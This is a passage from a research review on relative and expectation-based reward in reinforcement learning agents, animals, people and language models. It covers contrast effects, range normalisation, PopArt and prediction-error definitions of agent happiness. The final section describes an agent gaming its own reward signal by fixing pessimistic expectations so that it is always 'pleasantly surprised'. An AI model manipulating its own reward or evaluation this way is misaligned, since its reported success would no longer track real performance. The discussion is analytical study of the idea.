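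Chalmers and Luczak tested the new rule on a choice between seven arms. One arm succeeded 90% of the time, one always failed, and the others were in between. Every 100 pulls the odds rotated, so the best arm became the worst. The ordinary learner did better at first, but the new rule soon overtook it. With many arms the advantage reversed, because the new rule made the agent cautious, and it took so long to settle on a new arm that the odds sometimes changed again first. A neural network with the new rule showed the same pattern when classifying points whose labels changed every 100 steps.

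The parameter search allowed learning rates up to 2 for both learners and used different bandits from the final test. The gridworld studies took neither precaution. The ordinary learner was still at some disadvantage, because both learners used softmax choice and the search included only three levels of randomness. Even at the least random level, a learner with accurate estimates for the seven arms would pick the best arm a little under half the time. The search usually selected a learning rate between 0.7 and 1.5 for the ordinary learner, perhaps partly because such high rates exaggerate the differences between arms and so make its choices less random. A search with less random settings might have narrowed the gap.

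Kim and Kang (2026) describe a much more elaborate agent in *Biologically-inspired emotional processing for adaptive decision-making in non-stationary environments*. The agent has eight signals named after emotions, several of which compare reward with a reference point. For example, "fear" rises when a reward is more than 0.15 below the previous one, and "anger" rises when it is more than 0.2 below an expected level. The signals affect the agent's choices directly instead of entering its reward. The agent also has a memory of surprising events and a learning rate that rises after large errors.

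Kim and Kang compared it with other methods in three tasks with five arms and 200 pulls. UCB in the table is the standard rule, which keeps using every past reward, however old.

| Task | Agent with emotions | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| One sudden reversal | 0.819 | 0.769 |
| Regular alternation every 40 pulls | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| Random changes with false signals | 0.762 | 0.674 |

The agent did better in the two tasks with less predictable changes, but its emotion signals don't explain its advantage in the reversal task. Removing all eight signals raised its score there by 0.05%. Removing the memory and the adjustable learning rate as well lowered the score by only 2.2%, to about 0.80, which is still above UCB's. So most of the advantage came from the basic agent that remained, which has a constant learning rate.

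The comparison with methods designed for changing environments is also fairly weak evidence. One of these methods was a version of UCB that keeps only the latest 100 rewards from each arm. In a task of 200 pulls with one change in the middle, it discards nothing before the change and very little afterwards. Its exploration bonus was also four times as large as that of ordinary UCB, which may be why it did worse. A window of 20 rewards would have been a better test.

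In *Hedonic Value*, Cos-Aguilera, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) studied another agent whose reward depends on its own condition. They found that how an agent adjusts reward to its motivational state strongly influenced how well it adapted to different distributions of resources. However, motivational state is closer to hunger than to expectation, so their result is about satiation, not reward relative to expectations.

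### Contrast effects in animals

Animals react to a change in reward as though comparing it with past rewards. In an experiment published in 1942, Leo Crespi trained rats to run along an alley for food. Rats that had received a large reward and then got a smaller one ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received the smaller one. Rats whose reward had increased ran faster than those that had always received the larger one. These effects are called negative and positive successive contrast, and later researchers have found the negative kind more consistently.

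A related effect appears when two situations keep alternating. For example, a pigeon can get food at random intervals by pecking a key that is red under one schedule and green under the other. If food becomes rarer on red, the pigeon pecks faster on green, even though food on green is as frequent as before, and if food becomes more frequent on red, it pecks more slowly on green. In *A Theory of Behavioral Contrast*, Killeen describes this as a striking example of behaviour being strongly affected by events at other times.

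An ordinary learner with a learning rate below 1 doesn't explain Crespi's results. If its estimate is 10 and the reward drops to 4, the estimate falls gradually towards 4 but never goes below it. An Expect agent with an effective learning rate of 1.71 would overshoot. Its estimate would drop from 10 to −0.3 after one small reward, then rise to 7 after the next. Rats instead recover gradually, so this agent is also a poor model of them.

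John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston showed in a 2013 *Science* paper that contrast can arise without relative reward. In their model, conditions switch unpredictably between rich and poor, and an animal has to decide how hard to work for food. It can't be sure which conditions will come next, so it uses past experience as a guide.

In a simplified example, an animal needs 10 units of food over the next ten days. A day of foraging yields 5 units in rich conditions and 1 in poor conditions, with the same risk from predators in both. Today is poor. An animal that has mostly known rich conditions expects at least two rich days soon, so it can stay safe today and get all its food then. An animal that has known only poor conditions expects no improvement and has to forage every day. The first animal therefore forages less than the second in identical conditions, an effect called negative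 contrast.

When conditions today are rich, an animal used to poor conditions should forage as much as it can, since the opportunity may not last, while an animal used to rich conditions can forage less. This difference is called positive contrast. Both animals are making sensible use of what they know about an uncertain world, though an observer who considers only today's conditions would think they were overreacting to the change.

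Both animals in this example value food in absolute terms, so a unit of food is worth the same to each. They differ only in what they expect to find later. Contrast effects are therefore not good evidence that animals learn from relative reward, because an animal that cares only about absolute reward can show them too.

An experiment that varied how predictable the changes are could help distinguish the two explanations. If a signal reliably indicated how long the present conditions would last and what would follow, the animals' past experience would no longer help them predict the future. Contrast should then shrink or disappear under the model of McNamara and his colleagues, but persist if the animals were comparing each reward with the rewards they were used to.

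## Relative values and choices across contexts

People and animals often choose between options that they first encountered in different settings. A learner that remembers only how good each option was relative to others in its setting can end up preferring the one that gives less reward. Remembering relative values also has an advantage, because a scale with limited precision can represent small differences only if it covers a small range.

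The main model of this kind of memory is range normalisation, which turns a reward $r$ into

$$\frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest outcomes available in the context. The best outcome therefore counts as 1 and the worst as 0, whether the stakes are pennies or thousands. As *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* explains, the number of options in the context makes no difference under this rule. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the rule discards the size of the stakes.

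### A limited scale that adapts

Suppose an agent registers rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scale covers rewards from 0 to 1,000, rewards of 100 and 101 register as 0.100 and 0.101. An agent that reads each reward once will rank them correctly only 50.3% of the time. It would need about 20,000 readings of each to reduce the standard error of the difference to the size of the difference itself. If the scale covers only rewards from 100 to 101, the same two rewards register as 0 and 1, and one reading of each is almost always enough to rank them correctly.

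The economists Rayo and Becker (2007) use this idea in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* to explain why happiness depends on a moving reference point. They treat evolution as a designer who wants a forager to collect as much food as possible but can steer it only through its feelings. In the 2005 draft, they assume that happiness is bounded between 0 and 1 and that the forager can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small threshold.

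The argument needs both assumptions. If the forager could detect any difference, however small, every happiness function that rises with the harvest would lead it to the best action. If happiness had no limits, evolution could make the function so steep that all differences became obvious. With both constraints, the function can't be steep everywhere, so evolution has to make it steep where that helps the forager most.

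Rayo and Becker prove that the best happiness function is a single step, equal to 1 if the harvest reaches a reference point and 0 if it falls short. As the threshold for telling actions apart shrinks, the best reference point approaches the average harvest from the best available action.

For example, suppose one route yields 105 fruits on average and another yields 100, each with a standard deviation of 10 due to luck. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 1,000, the routes differ in expected happiness by only 0.005. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 105 fruits, the better route brings happiness 50% of the time and the other 31%, a difference of 0.19. A forager that can't detect differences below 0.05 will find the better route only with the jump.

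The step has to move when conditions change. If a good season adds 50 fruits to both routes and the step stays at 105, each route satisfies the forager more than 99.99% of the time, so the forager can no longer tell them apart. Moving the step to 155 restores the difference of 0.19.

The best reference point uses any information that helps to predict the harvest. If conditions drift at random from one period to the next, it is simply the last harvest. If neighbours share the same weather, the forager should compare its own improvement since the last period with theirs. (A forager might try to cheat by collecting less today so that tomorrow's target is easier. In the model this doesn't pay if future happiness counts for less than present happiness and the weights on past harvests are positive and add up to no more than 1.)

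This is a theory of what evolution would favour. The sharp step is an extreme result that requires the happiness function to reflect everything the forager knows about the possible harvests. Rayo and Becker point out that a gentler slope would work better if the forager knew more than evolution could build into the function.

Neurons do adapt their scale, though not to this extreme. Neurons in the retina adjust their responses to the surrounding light, and *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* describes the same principle in neurons that encode value. The principle, called efficient coding, is that neurons should use their limited range of firing rates to carry as much information as possible. In monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less steeply to value when the available values cover a wider range, but Conen and Padoa-Schioppa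 (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, found that they adjust only part of the way.

The adaptive scale does not hurt the forager in Rayo and Becker's model, because each period is a separate project and the forager judges all available actions against the same reference point. Problems arise when a learner stores values from one scale and later compares them with values from another.

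### How a ranking reverses

An agent might face a poor context, where every outcome is 0 or 1, and a rich one, where every outcome is 0 or 10. Each context has two options, one that gives the higher outcome 75% of the time and one that gives it 25% of the time.

| Option | Average reward | Range-normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| Rich context, better option | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Rich context, worse option | 2.5 | 0.25 |
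| Poor context, better option | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Poor context, worse option | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Within each context, the better option has the higher normalised value. But a learner that has to choose between the better poor option and the worse rich one compares 0.75 with 0.25 and takes the poor option, which yields 1.75 less on average. The two better options have the same normalised value, so a learner choosing between them is indifferent. If it picks at random, it loses even more, 3.375 per choice on average.

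Subtracting the average outcome alone can also reverse the ranking. If the learner tries both options equally often, the average is 0.5 in the poor context and 5 in the rich one. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.25 for the better poor option and −2.5 for the worse rich one. The better rich option still ranks highest, at 2.5.

Practice within the original contexts doesn't help, because the normalised values are already exactly right for those contexts. A shortened horizon, which caused the reversal at the fork, isn't the cause here, because every reward is immediate.

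### Experiments with people

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, wanted to explain how people learn to avoid losses. An ordinary Q-learner is worse at learning to avoid losses than to seek gains. Suppose two symbols lose €0.50 with probabilities of 25% and 75%, so they average −12.5 and −37.5 cents. Once the learner favours the better symbol, it seldom tries the other, whose estimate stays too close to its starting value of 0. The learner therefore underestimates the difference between the two symbols. When Palminteri and colleagues fitted a Q-learner to people's choices, the final gap between its estimates was 25.6 cents for gains but only 15.9 cents for losses.

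In one study, 28 volunteers learned equally well from gains and losses. A learner that subtracts the context's average value from each outcome would do the same. If a pair of symbols loses 25 cents on average, losing nothing counts as a gain of 25 cents, so the learner gets a positive signal whenever it avoids a loss.

This learner should also make mistakes when comparing options from different contexts, and people did. In each session, the volunteers saw four pairs of symbols, 24 times each. For two of the pairs, they also saw the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen. After the last session, they chose between every possible pair of the eight symbols, without feedback. Among the symbols for which they had seen both outcomes, they chose the better loss symbol, which averaged −12.5 cents, more often than the worse gain symbol, which averaged +12.5 cents. This reversal did not appear for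 the symbols where they had seen only the outcomes of their own choices.

People still remembered something about absolute value. They chose the better gain symbol more often than the better loss symbol, although a purely relative learner would rate the two equally. They also had little reason to remember absolute values, since they didn't know the final test was coming and no money depended on it.

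Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, studied the first choice people made after a sudden change of context. Participants chose between paired symbols and always saw the outcomes of both. In one test, a pair with reward probabilities of 70% and 50% alternated with a pair at 50% and 30%. After 30 rounds of each, the better symbols from the two pairs appeared together without warning. One had a reward probability of 70% and the other 50%, but each was 20 percentage points above its old partner. On the first of these choices, participants picked the 70% symbol no more often than chance.

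The surprise might have confused participants, so Klein and colleagues also had them choose between two symbols that had been rewarded equally often, for example 80% of the time. One had previously appeared with a 20% symbol and the other with a 60% symbol. Participants favoured the symbol that had been paired with the worse alternative, whereas confusion would have produced no preference. The result held in separate groups of 30 and 24 people.

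A third group, of 21 people, even preferred a worse option. They learned about one pair of symbols that paid 60% and 10% of the time and another that paid 80% and 70% of the time. When later offered the better symbol from each pair, they tended to pick the 60% symbol over the 80% one on their first choice. Brain scans of the second group suggested that people were learning the difference in value between paired symbols. Activity in the striatum, a region where prediction errors are thought to drive learning, rose when the chosen symbol paid and fell when the rejected one did.

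These two studies varied the probability and sign of the rewards but not their size. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) also varied size. Its 60 participants learned about pairs of symbols that could win or lose either €1 or 10 cents, again with probabilities of 75% and 25%. In the final test, people chose the better 10-cent gain symbol 71% of the time it appeared and the worse €1 gain symbol 41% of the time, although the first pays 7.5 cents on average and the second 25. These rates cover choices against all the other symbols, but people also chose the 10-cent symbol more often when the two were paired.

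The best model mixed absolute and relative learning, since neither fitted the data alone. It gave a weight $\omega$ to a relative reward (1 for the better outcome in a context and 0 for the worse) and a weight $1 - \omega$ to the reward in euros. With $\omega = 0.5$, a gain of 10 cents counts as 0.55, so the better 10-cent symbol is worth 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41, while the worse €1 symbol is worth only 0.25.

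In this model, a little relative coding is enough to reverse the ranking. The better 10-cent symbol ranks higher whenever $\omega$ is above about 0.26. In the final test, the average weight was above this threshold in both groups, at 0.34 for people who had seen only their own outcomes and 0.58 for people who had also seen the other outcome half the time.

Relative coding seemed to help within contexts. Participants with higher weights on relative value made better choices in the 10-cent pairs and worse ones in the final test. But Bavard and colleagues estimated the weights from the participants' own choices, so these correlations arise partly from the estimation method and don't prove that relative coding caused either result.

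The relative model became more accurate as learning went on, and people who knew afterwards that the symbols came in fixed pairs tended to have higher weights. This suggests that people work out what each context offers and then judge outcomes against that. Passive habituation is a less likely explanation, because the pairs alternated throughout.

People could in principle get the benefits of rescaling without the reversal if they stored values in euros and rescaled them only when choosing. Bavard and colleagues tested a model that does this, and it fitted worse than the mixture. A model in which each extra cent counts for less than the one before also fitted worse overall. It fitted about as well as the mixture in the learning phase but worse in the final test.

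In *Two sides of the same coin*, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) tested the paradoxical prediction that the more easily people learn what a context offers, the more completely they rescale its rewards and the more mistakes they make afterwards. They gave 800 people eight versions of a task that used the rewards in the table above. The versions that made learning easier did lead to more mistakes when people chose between options from different contexts.

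LNC2, Palminteri's laboratory in Paris, suggests that better and faster decisions now compensate for occasional mistakes later, since people don't know what task comes next. Whether they do depends on how often people have to compare options across contexts in everyday life. The laboratory lists the effect on everyday decisions as an open question.

The effect doesn't seem to be limited to one culture. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* reports on 561 people from 11 countries who did a similar task. They chose correctly about 80% of the time, whether the options in a pair differed by 5 points on average or by only 0.5. A learner that used absolute rewards would normally find the larger difference much easier. People in all 11 countries made context-dependent choices.

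### Reaching the goal of the moment

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) offers a different explanation for the same mistakes. It proposes that people aim to get the best outcome on offer and reward themselves when they do. Winning 10 cents when the alternative was nothing meets that goal, and so does winning €1. The model values each outcome as a weighted sum of the money and this intrinsic reward.

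When a context has only two outcomes, the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart, because range normalisation and a private reward for success both turn the outcomes into 1 and 0. In one data set that Molinaro and Collins analysed, 75 people chose between the better options from loss contexts, which lost 0.10 or 0.20 on average, and the worse options from gain contexts, which gained 0.10 or 0.20. They chose correctly only 40% of the time, and both models described their behaviour adequately.

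A context with three outcomes is more informative. If an agent can get 0, 5 or 10, range normalisation gives the middle outcome a value of 0.5. An agent that rewards itself only for the best outcome gets no private reward for 5 when 10 was available. In Bavard and Palminteri's 2023 experiments with three options, people valued the middle option closer to the worst than to the halfway point. This resembles the behaviour of an agent that mostly counts successes, but Bavard and Palminteri also explained it with a range rule that shrinks intermediate values.

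Another possible test keeps the range the same and varies how often the middle option is the best one available. Choosing an option worth 5 counts as a success when the alternative is worth 0, but not when it is worth 10. If two options are both worth 5, a person who counts successes should prefer the one that has more often appeared beside a worse alternative. Under a range rule that uses the same limits for both, they should be equally attractive.

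Molinaro and Collins compared the models in seven studies, including a preregistered experiment of their own. They report that their model explained people's choices at least as well as range normalisation did. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people make these mistakes because their brains have a limited scale or because they are trying to win each round.

The instructions may then matter a good deal. *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands* (Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which two groups had the same learning experience, but only one was led to expect choices across contexts. That group learned values that were closer to absolute. Either a change of goal or a value scale that adjusts to the choices people expect could explain this. In both cases, relative coding in people is at least partly a response to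 the task, and experiments with a surprise final test probably exaggerate how often people make such mistakes when they know about the test in advance.

### Starlings, locusts and bees

Animals can also carry a value from one setting to another, but the best-known examples depend on hunger. In 2004 Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik reported that starlings preferred a food source they had learned about while hungry to an equally good one they had learned about after being fed. Lorena Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer found a similar preference in desert locusts in 2006.

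An animal would behave this way if it remembered the benefit it felt rather than the amount of food. If a meal is worth 3 to a hungry bird and 1 to a fed one, the bird remembers two identical meals as 3 and 1. Even if the source it found while fed offered twice as much food, the bird might remember that source as 2 and still choose the smaller meal. This is closer to satiation than to a comparison with expectations, because the meal really was worth more to the hungry bird. The bird's mistake is to use the remembered values later, when it is equally hungry whichever source it visits.

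The bias may do little harm in nature. If an animal usually finds one kind of food when it is hungry and another when it is not, it will rarely have to choose between them. Because the same bias appears in such distantly related animals, Pompilio and her colleagues inferred that it is probably a sensible solution to common problems of choice.

In a more direct comparison between rewards, cited by Klein and colleagues, honeybees trained to expect a 50% sugar solution were more likely to leave a 20% solution than bees that had only ever had the 20% solution. This behavior, like the contrast effect in Crespi's rats, could arise in an animal that values sugar in absolute terms but expects to find something better elsewhere.

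### Language models

Some language models have made the same mistakes as people. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B to choose repeatedly between pairs of options and earn as much as possible. Both models tended to choose options that had done well relative to their alternatives, even when another option had yielded more. The bias grew when the prompt included more explicit comparisons between outcomes, and it disappeared when the researchers told the models to estimate each option's expected outcome.

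Every prompt included a complete record of past outcomes, so limited memory can't explain this result. The models used that record properly only when the prompt included instructions on what to calculate.

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, 2024) extended the work to several tasks and models. Adding explicit comparisons to the prompt improved choices between options that the models had already seen together, but worsened choices in new combinations. People show the same trade-off, and here the experimenter produced it directly by changing the prompt. A simple reinforcement learning model with relative rewards described the language models' choices well.

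Hayes also found signs of relative values in the final hidden layer of a model that had only been trained to predict text. This preliminary result suggests that the bias doesn't come entirely from the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. It could come from human writing, which is full of comparisons, but the experiment doesn't show that.

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so they may calculate expected payoffs without being asked. Testing this with the original prompts would be easy, but the test would also need to include new combinations of options, because a model could choose perfectly within the original pairs and still have the bias.

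### Rescaling without the reversal

Artificial learners also benefit from rescaling. Suppose an agent uses softmax to choose between two levers. One gives a reward of 100 three quarters of the time, the other gives 100 a quarter of the time, and both otherwise give nothing. If the agent's first pull of the worse lever is rewarded while its estimate for the better lever is still 0, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the worse lever's estimate to 10. Softmax then picks the worse lever more than 99.99% of the time. If the reward is 0.01 instead of 100, the estimates never differ by more than 0.01, and the agent keeps choosing almost at random.

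In simulations that L'Hôtellier (2024) described in a thread, an ordinary learner performed no better than chance when rewards were very large or very small, while a learner with range normalisation performed well at every scale. The preprint *Achieving Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning Performance with Reward Range Normalization* presents this human bias as a useful idea for machines. But an agent that stores only normalised values would show the same preference reversal as people if it later had to choose between options from different contexts.

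Reward clipping, an older shortcut, has a similar drawback. Many early agents for Atari games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning rates would suit all the games. Rewards of 10 and 1,600 both became 1, so the agent had no reason to prefer the larger one.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced a better method called PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". A target here is the return that the network is learning to predict. PopArt keeps a running estimate of the targets' average $\mu$ and of their spread $\sigma$, and trains the network to predict the rescaled target $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. If the network's output for a situation $x$ is $g(x)$, the agent's actual value estimate is

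$$f(x) = \sigma\,g(x) + \mu$$

The network therefore always works with numbers of a convenient size, while the agent can still read its estimates in the original units.

Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, the old outputs would mean something different. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network. If that layer computes $g = w \cdot h + b$ from the features $h$ below it, and the new average and spread are $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the adjustment is

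$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Substituting these into $\sigma'(w' \cdot h + b') + \mu'$ gives exactly $\sigma(w \cdot h + b) + \mu$, so every value estimate stays the same, including those for situations the agent hasn't visited for a long time.

An agent that stores relative values can rank a worse option above a better one from another context. Suppose the agent learns the poor context first, with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. It stores the better poor option, worth 0.75, as (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. It then moves to the rich context, where the average and spread both rise to 5, and stores the worse rich option, worth 2.5, as −0.5.

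If the old output stayed at 0.5, the agent would convert it to 5 × 0.5 + 5 = 7.5, ten times the true value, and prefer the poor option. PopArt instead changes the stored output to −0.85, which still converts to 5 × (−0.85) + 5 = 0.75. The agent compares 0.75 with 2.5 and correctly chooses the rich option.

Rescaling isn't harmful as long as the learner can undo it. With range normalisation, the learner could do this by remembering the lowest and highest outcomes in each context. A value of 0.75 on a range from 0 to 1 would convert back to 0.75, and a value of 0.25 on a range from 0 to 10 would convert back to 2.5. People's choices in the experiments suggest that they keep only some of this information.

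Limited precision is still a problem with PopArt. With a spread of 5, an error of 0.1 in the network's output becomes an error of 0.5 in the value estimate. That is as large as the difference between the two poor options, so an agent that returns to the poor context may have trouble telling them apart until the scale adapts.

A designer can reduce this problem by keeping a separate average and spread for each task. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses this method to train a single agent on many games. After each learning update, the program updates these statistics, then adjusts the last layer to preserve the value estimates. The statistics change slowly, with a step size of 0.0003 that needed no tuning.

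In this version, the program also uses the rescaled numbers to update the policy, so a game with scores in the thousands doesn't have far more influence than a game with scores below ten. When its network can't play every game well, the agent may now give up hundreds of points in one game for a small gain in a low-scoring one. That suits a designer who wants good play in every game, but not one who wants the largest total score.

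## Satisfaction and performance in agents with relative reward

If an agent's subjective reward measures its satisfaction, relative reward can help the agent succeed at its task while giving it very little satisfaction. In several of the simulations, the agents that earned the most objective reward had negative subjective reward for much of their lives. Whether this resembles unhappiness depends partly on how happiness relates to reward and expectation in people.

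### Momentary happiness in people

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. They got richer during the experiment but no happier. The best model of their ratings was

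$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}C_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}E_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}D_j$$

where $C_j$ is the sure amount if the person took it on trial $j$, $E_j$ is the average value of the gamble if the person gambled, and $D_j$ is the prediction error, the outcome of the gamble minus $E_j$. The number $\lambda$ determines how fast the effect of an event fades. It averaged 0.61, so winning £1 five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of winning it now.

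All three weights were positive, and Daswani and Leike give their averages as 0.52, 0.35 and 0.80. With these weights, winning nothing when the alternative was winning £2 changes happiness by 0.35 × 1 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.45. Winning nothing when the alternative was losing £2 changes it by +0.45.

A high expectation therefore makes people happier while they wait and less happy once they know the outcome, and the second effect is larger. Rutledge and colleagues illustrate this with an airline that warns of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay before announcing a delay of one hour. If each hour counts as −1, the warning creates an expectation of −3, and the announcement is a pleasant surprise of 2. The total effect on happiness is 0.35 × (−3) + 0.80 × 2 = 0.55, compared with −0.80 for an unexpected one-hour delay. But the passengers' happiness is at −1.05 until they hear the good news, so lowering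 expectations is less attractive when the wait is long.

The model explained about 47% of the variation in a person's ratings, and its weights had the same pattern in a smartphone version with 18,420 players. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also found a larger weight for prediction errors than for expected values in laboratory, online and clinical data. But the model's advantage over simpler ones can be small. In an experiment that hid some of the outcomes, it explained a median of 43% of the variation, compared with 39% for a version that used the gamble's outcome instead of the prediction error. The same experiment provided separate evidence that expectations affect happiness, because choosing a promising gamble made people happier even if they never saw the outcome.

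Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tested which kind of surprise matters for happiness. Their 75 participants bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points each car would pay, but the points were random on every trial, so only the winner helped them predict later races. Happiness followed surprise about who won more closely than surprise about the points. If a car with an 80% chance wins, for example, the surprise about who won is 0.2 whether the prize is large or small.

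The title is a little too strong, because winning a race may be rewarding in itself. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* supports this possibility. It used a task that combined money with a test of skill, in which performing well earned nothing extra. Money alone explained 19% of the variation in happiness, while money and successful performance together explained 26%.

Some models treat mood as a running average of prediction errors. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* explains that mood then depends on how fast rewards are improving. Someone whose income is climbing from 10 to 20 would be in a better mood than someone who has always earned 100. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes that such a mood helps an animal predict reward, while reward remains the animal's goal. If an animal finds more fruit than expected on several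 trees in a row, the season is probably good, and the animal should expect more from the other trees too.

### Prediction error as a definition of happiness

Daswani and Leike define the happiness of any reinforcement learning agent as its prediction error, $r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, and treat reward as pleasure. One formal reason for separating the two is that adding 100 to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change what the agent should do, so it shouldn't make the agent permanently happier. Prediction error meets this requirement once the agent's estimates have adjusted to the new rewards. But multiplying every reward by 10 still multiplies happiness by 10, so only the sign of happiness is meaningful. They concede that their definition therefore can't be used to compare how happy two agents are, although they had wanted it to allow this.

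Under this definition, rising rewards can make an agent unhappy. Daswani and Leike imagine Alice, who joins a trial of a drug that gives more pleasure with every dose but damages her quality of life later. Each pleasant injection is evidence that she didn't get the placebo, and the bad news outweighs the pleasure.

Another implication is that Q-learners tend to be unhappy if they keep exploring. Suppose an agent knows that one lever gives a reward of 10 and another gives 6, and it pulls the worse one 5% of the time. A Q-learner estimates the value of the best policy, which is 10, so each pull of the worse lever gives 4 less than it expects, and its average happiness is −0.2. An agent that uses SARSA, a method that estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, expects 9.8 and has an average happiness of 0. The two agents can make the same choices and earn the same reward, so their happiness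 differs only because they estimate different values.

Low expectations don't guarantee happiness either. In the two-room example, an agent that starts out slightly pessimistic about crossing never crosses, and its prediction errors are all 0. A slightly optimistic agent crosses and has an error of about −1, but its errors in the second room start near 2, shrink by 5% at each step, and add up to about 40 by the time it has fully adapted.

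### Subjective reward in the simulations

Dubey and colleagues instead assume that an agent's happiness at each step is its subjective reward. The next table shows this measure for agents whose only term is Compare. Each subjective reward is calculated as the published score minus the average aspiration level, with a weight of 1.

| Task | Aspiration level | Objective reward per step | Subjective reward per step |
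|---|---|---|---|
| One-time learning | 0.9 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| Lifetime learning, small grid | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Food that moves | 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.37 |
| Nearly identical arms | 3.5 | 0.96 | −2.54 |
| Constant drift, fixed level | 5 | 6.18 | 1.18 |
| Constant drift, rising level | 1.5 to 26.5 | 6.92 | −7.08 |

The last two rows show the conflict most clearly. The agent with the rising level earned 12% more than the one with the fixed level, but its subjective reward fell as its objective reward rose. By the end, even the best arm's reward was typically about 15 below the agent's aspiration. Dubey and colleagues compare this to wanting things without liking them. When the arms were nearly identical, the agent's dissatisfaction didn't improve its choices.

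A more contented agent can perform worse. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 is content with empty squares, so in lifetime learning it can collect a total subjective reward of 1,250 without ever eating, while the best-performing agent collects only about 150. An agent with a very high aspiration level is both dissatisfied and unsuccessful.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the best performers tend to be moderately unhappy, though this depends on how one measures unhappiness. The best agent in lifetime learning falls short of its aspiration on about 94% of steps, but each meal exceeds the aspiration by so much that the differences add up to a slightly positive total. Its subjective reward is lowest early in life and rises as it learns to find the food.

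The Expect agent shows something closer to hedonic adaptation. In lifetime learning, its subjective reward rose briefly at the first few meals and then stayed flat. If an agent with an Expect weight of 0.9 stays on the food, its first meal gives a subjective reward of 0.9. As the Q-value approaches 0.99, each meal gives only about 0.01, although the agent is eating just as much. When the food moved, agents with a low Expect weight had high subjective reward but found little food, and those with a high weight had very negative subjective reward and also did poorly.

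Dubey and colleagues describe a general trade-off between happiness and performance, and loosely compare it to a finding that slightly less happy people have higher incomes and more education than the happiest people. But the trade-off isn't necessary in their gridworlds. By the earlier algebra, an ordinary Q-learner with starting values of 90 makes the same choices as a Compare agent with an aspiration level of 0.9. In one-time learning, its average subjective reward would be 0.84, compared with −0.06 for the Compare agent. A designer could get the same performance without the negative rewards. The two agents' prediction errors are identical at every step, so they are equally happy by Daswani and Leike's definition.

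The same applies to the agents with inferred pain. In the environment where food moved, Petrowski and Gašić's best "chronic pain" agent with the Objective and Expect terms scored 4,215, and their best "normal pain" agent with the same terms scored 3,814. The normal agent's well-being (its subjective reward, including the penalty) dipped when the food moved but recovered before the agent found it again. Its total well-being was mostly positive, while the chronic agent's stayed negative. The chronic agent's momentary well-being rose to about 0 only when it was on the food.

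Petrowski and Gašić liken this to the relief an addict gets from a drug. There is a simpler explanation in the agent's weights. Food adds 0.4 to its subjective reward before the agent subtracts any expectation, and the pain penalty takes away 0.39 at every step. The two almost cancel when the agent is on the food, and elsewhere only the penalty is left. An ordinary Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.76, a learning rate of 0.39 and starting values of about 4.1 would make the same choices, and its reward would never be negative.

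The chronic agent's success was also unusual for its type. Chronic pain helped only when the weights were well chosen, and across all the settings that Petrowski and Gašić tried with these two terms, the worst performers were agents with chronic pain.

### Agents that control their own expectations

None of these agents could choose its own expectations. An agent that could, and whose goal was to be pleasantly surprised, would have an incentive to expect very little. If its estimates are frozen, its prediction errors add up to the true value of its policy minus its starting estimate, so lowering that estimate by 10 adds 10 to the sum without changing the reward it receives.

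Daswani and Leike describe an extreme version. Suppose rewards are never below −1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent fixes its estimate for every situation at −200. Its prediction error is then $r + 0.99 \times (-200) + 200 = r + 2$, which is at least 1 at every step. The agent is always happy, but it can't use its estimates to choose what to do because they are the same everywhere. Daswani and Leike add that pessimism discourages exploration, and suggest looking for environments that make a given learner happy instead of building a learner that pursues its own happiness.

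Gershman argues that a mixture of value and expected prediction error is hard to game. If an agent made everything rewarding, it would soon expect those rewards and stop being surprised. If it slowed its own learning to stay surprised, it would become worse at reaching its goals and so lose value. He suggests that people may differ in how they weight the two parts, which would make some more prone to self-deception.

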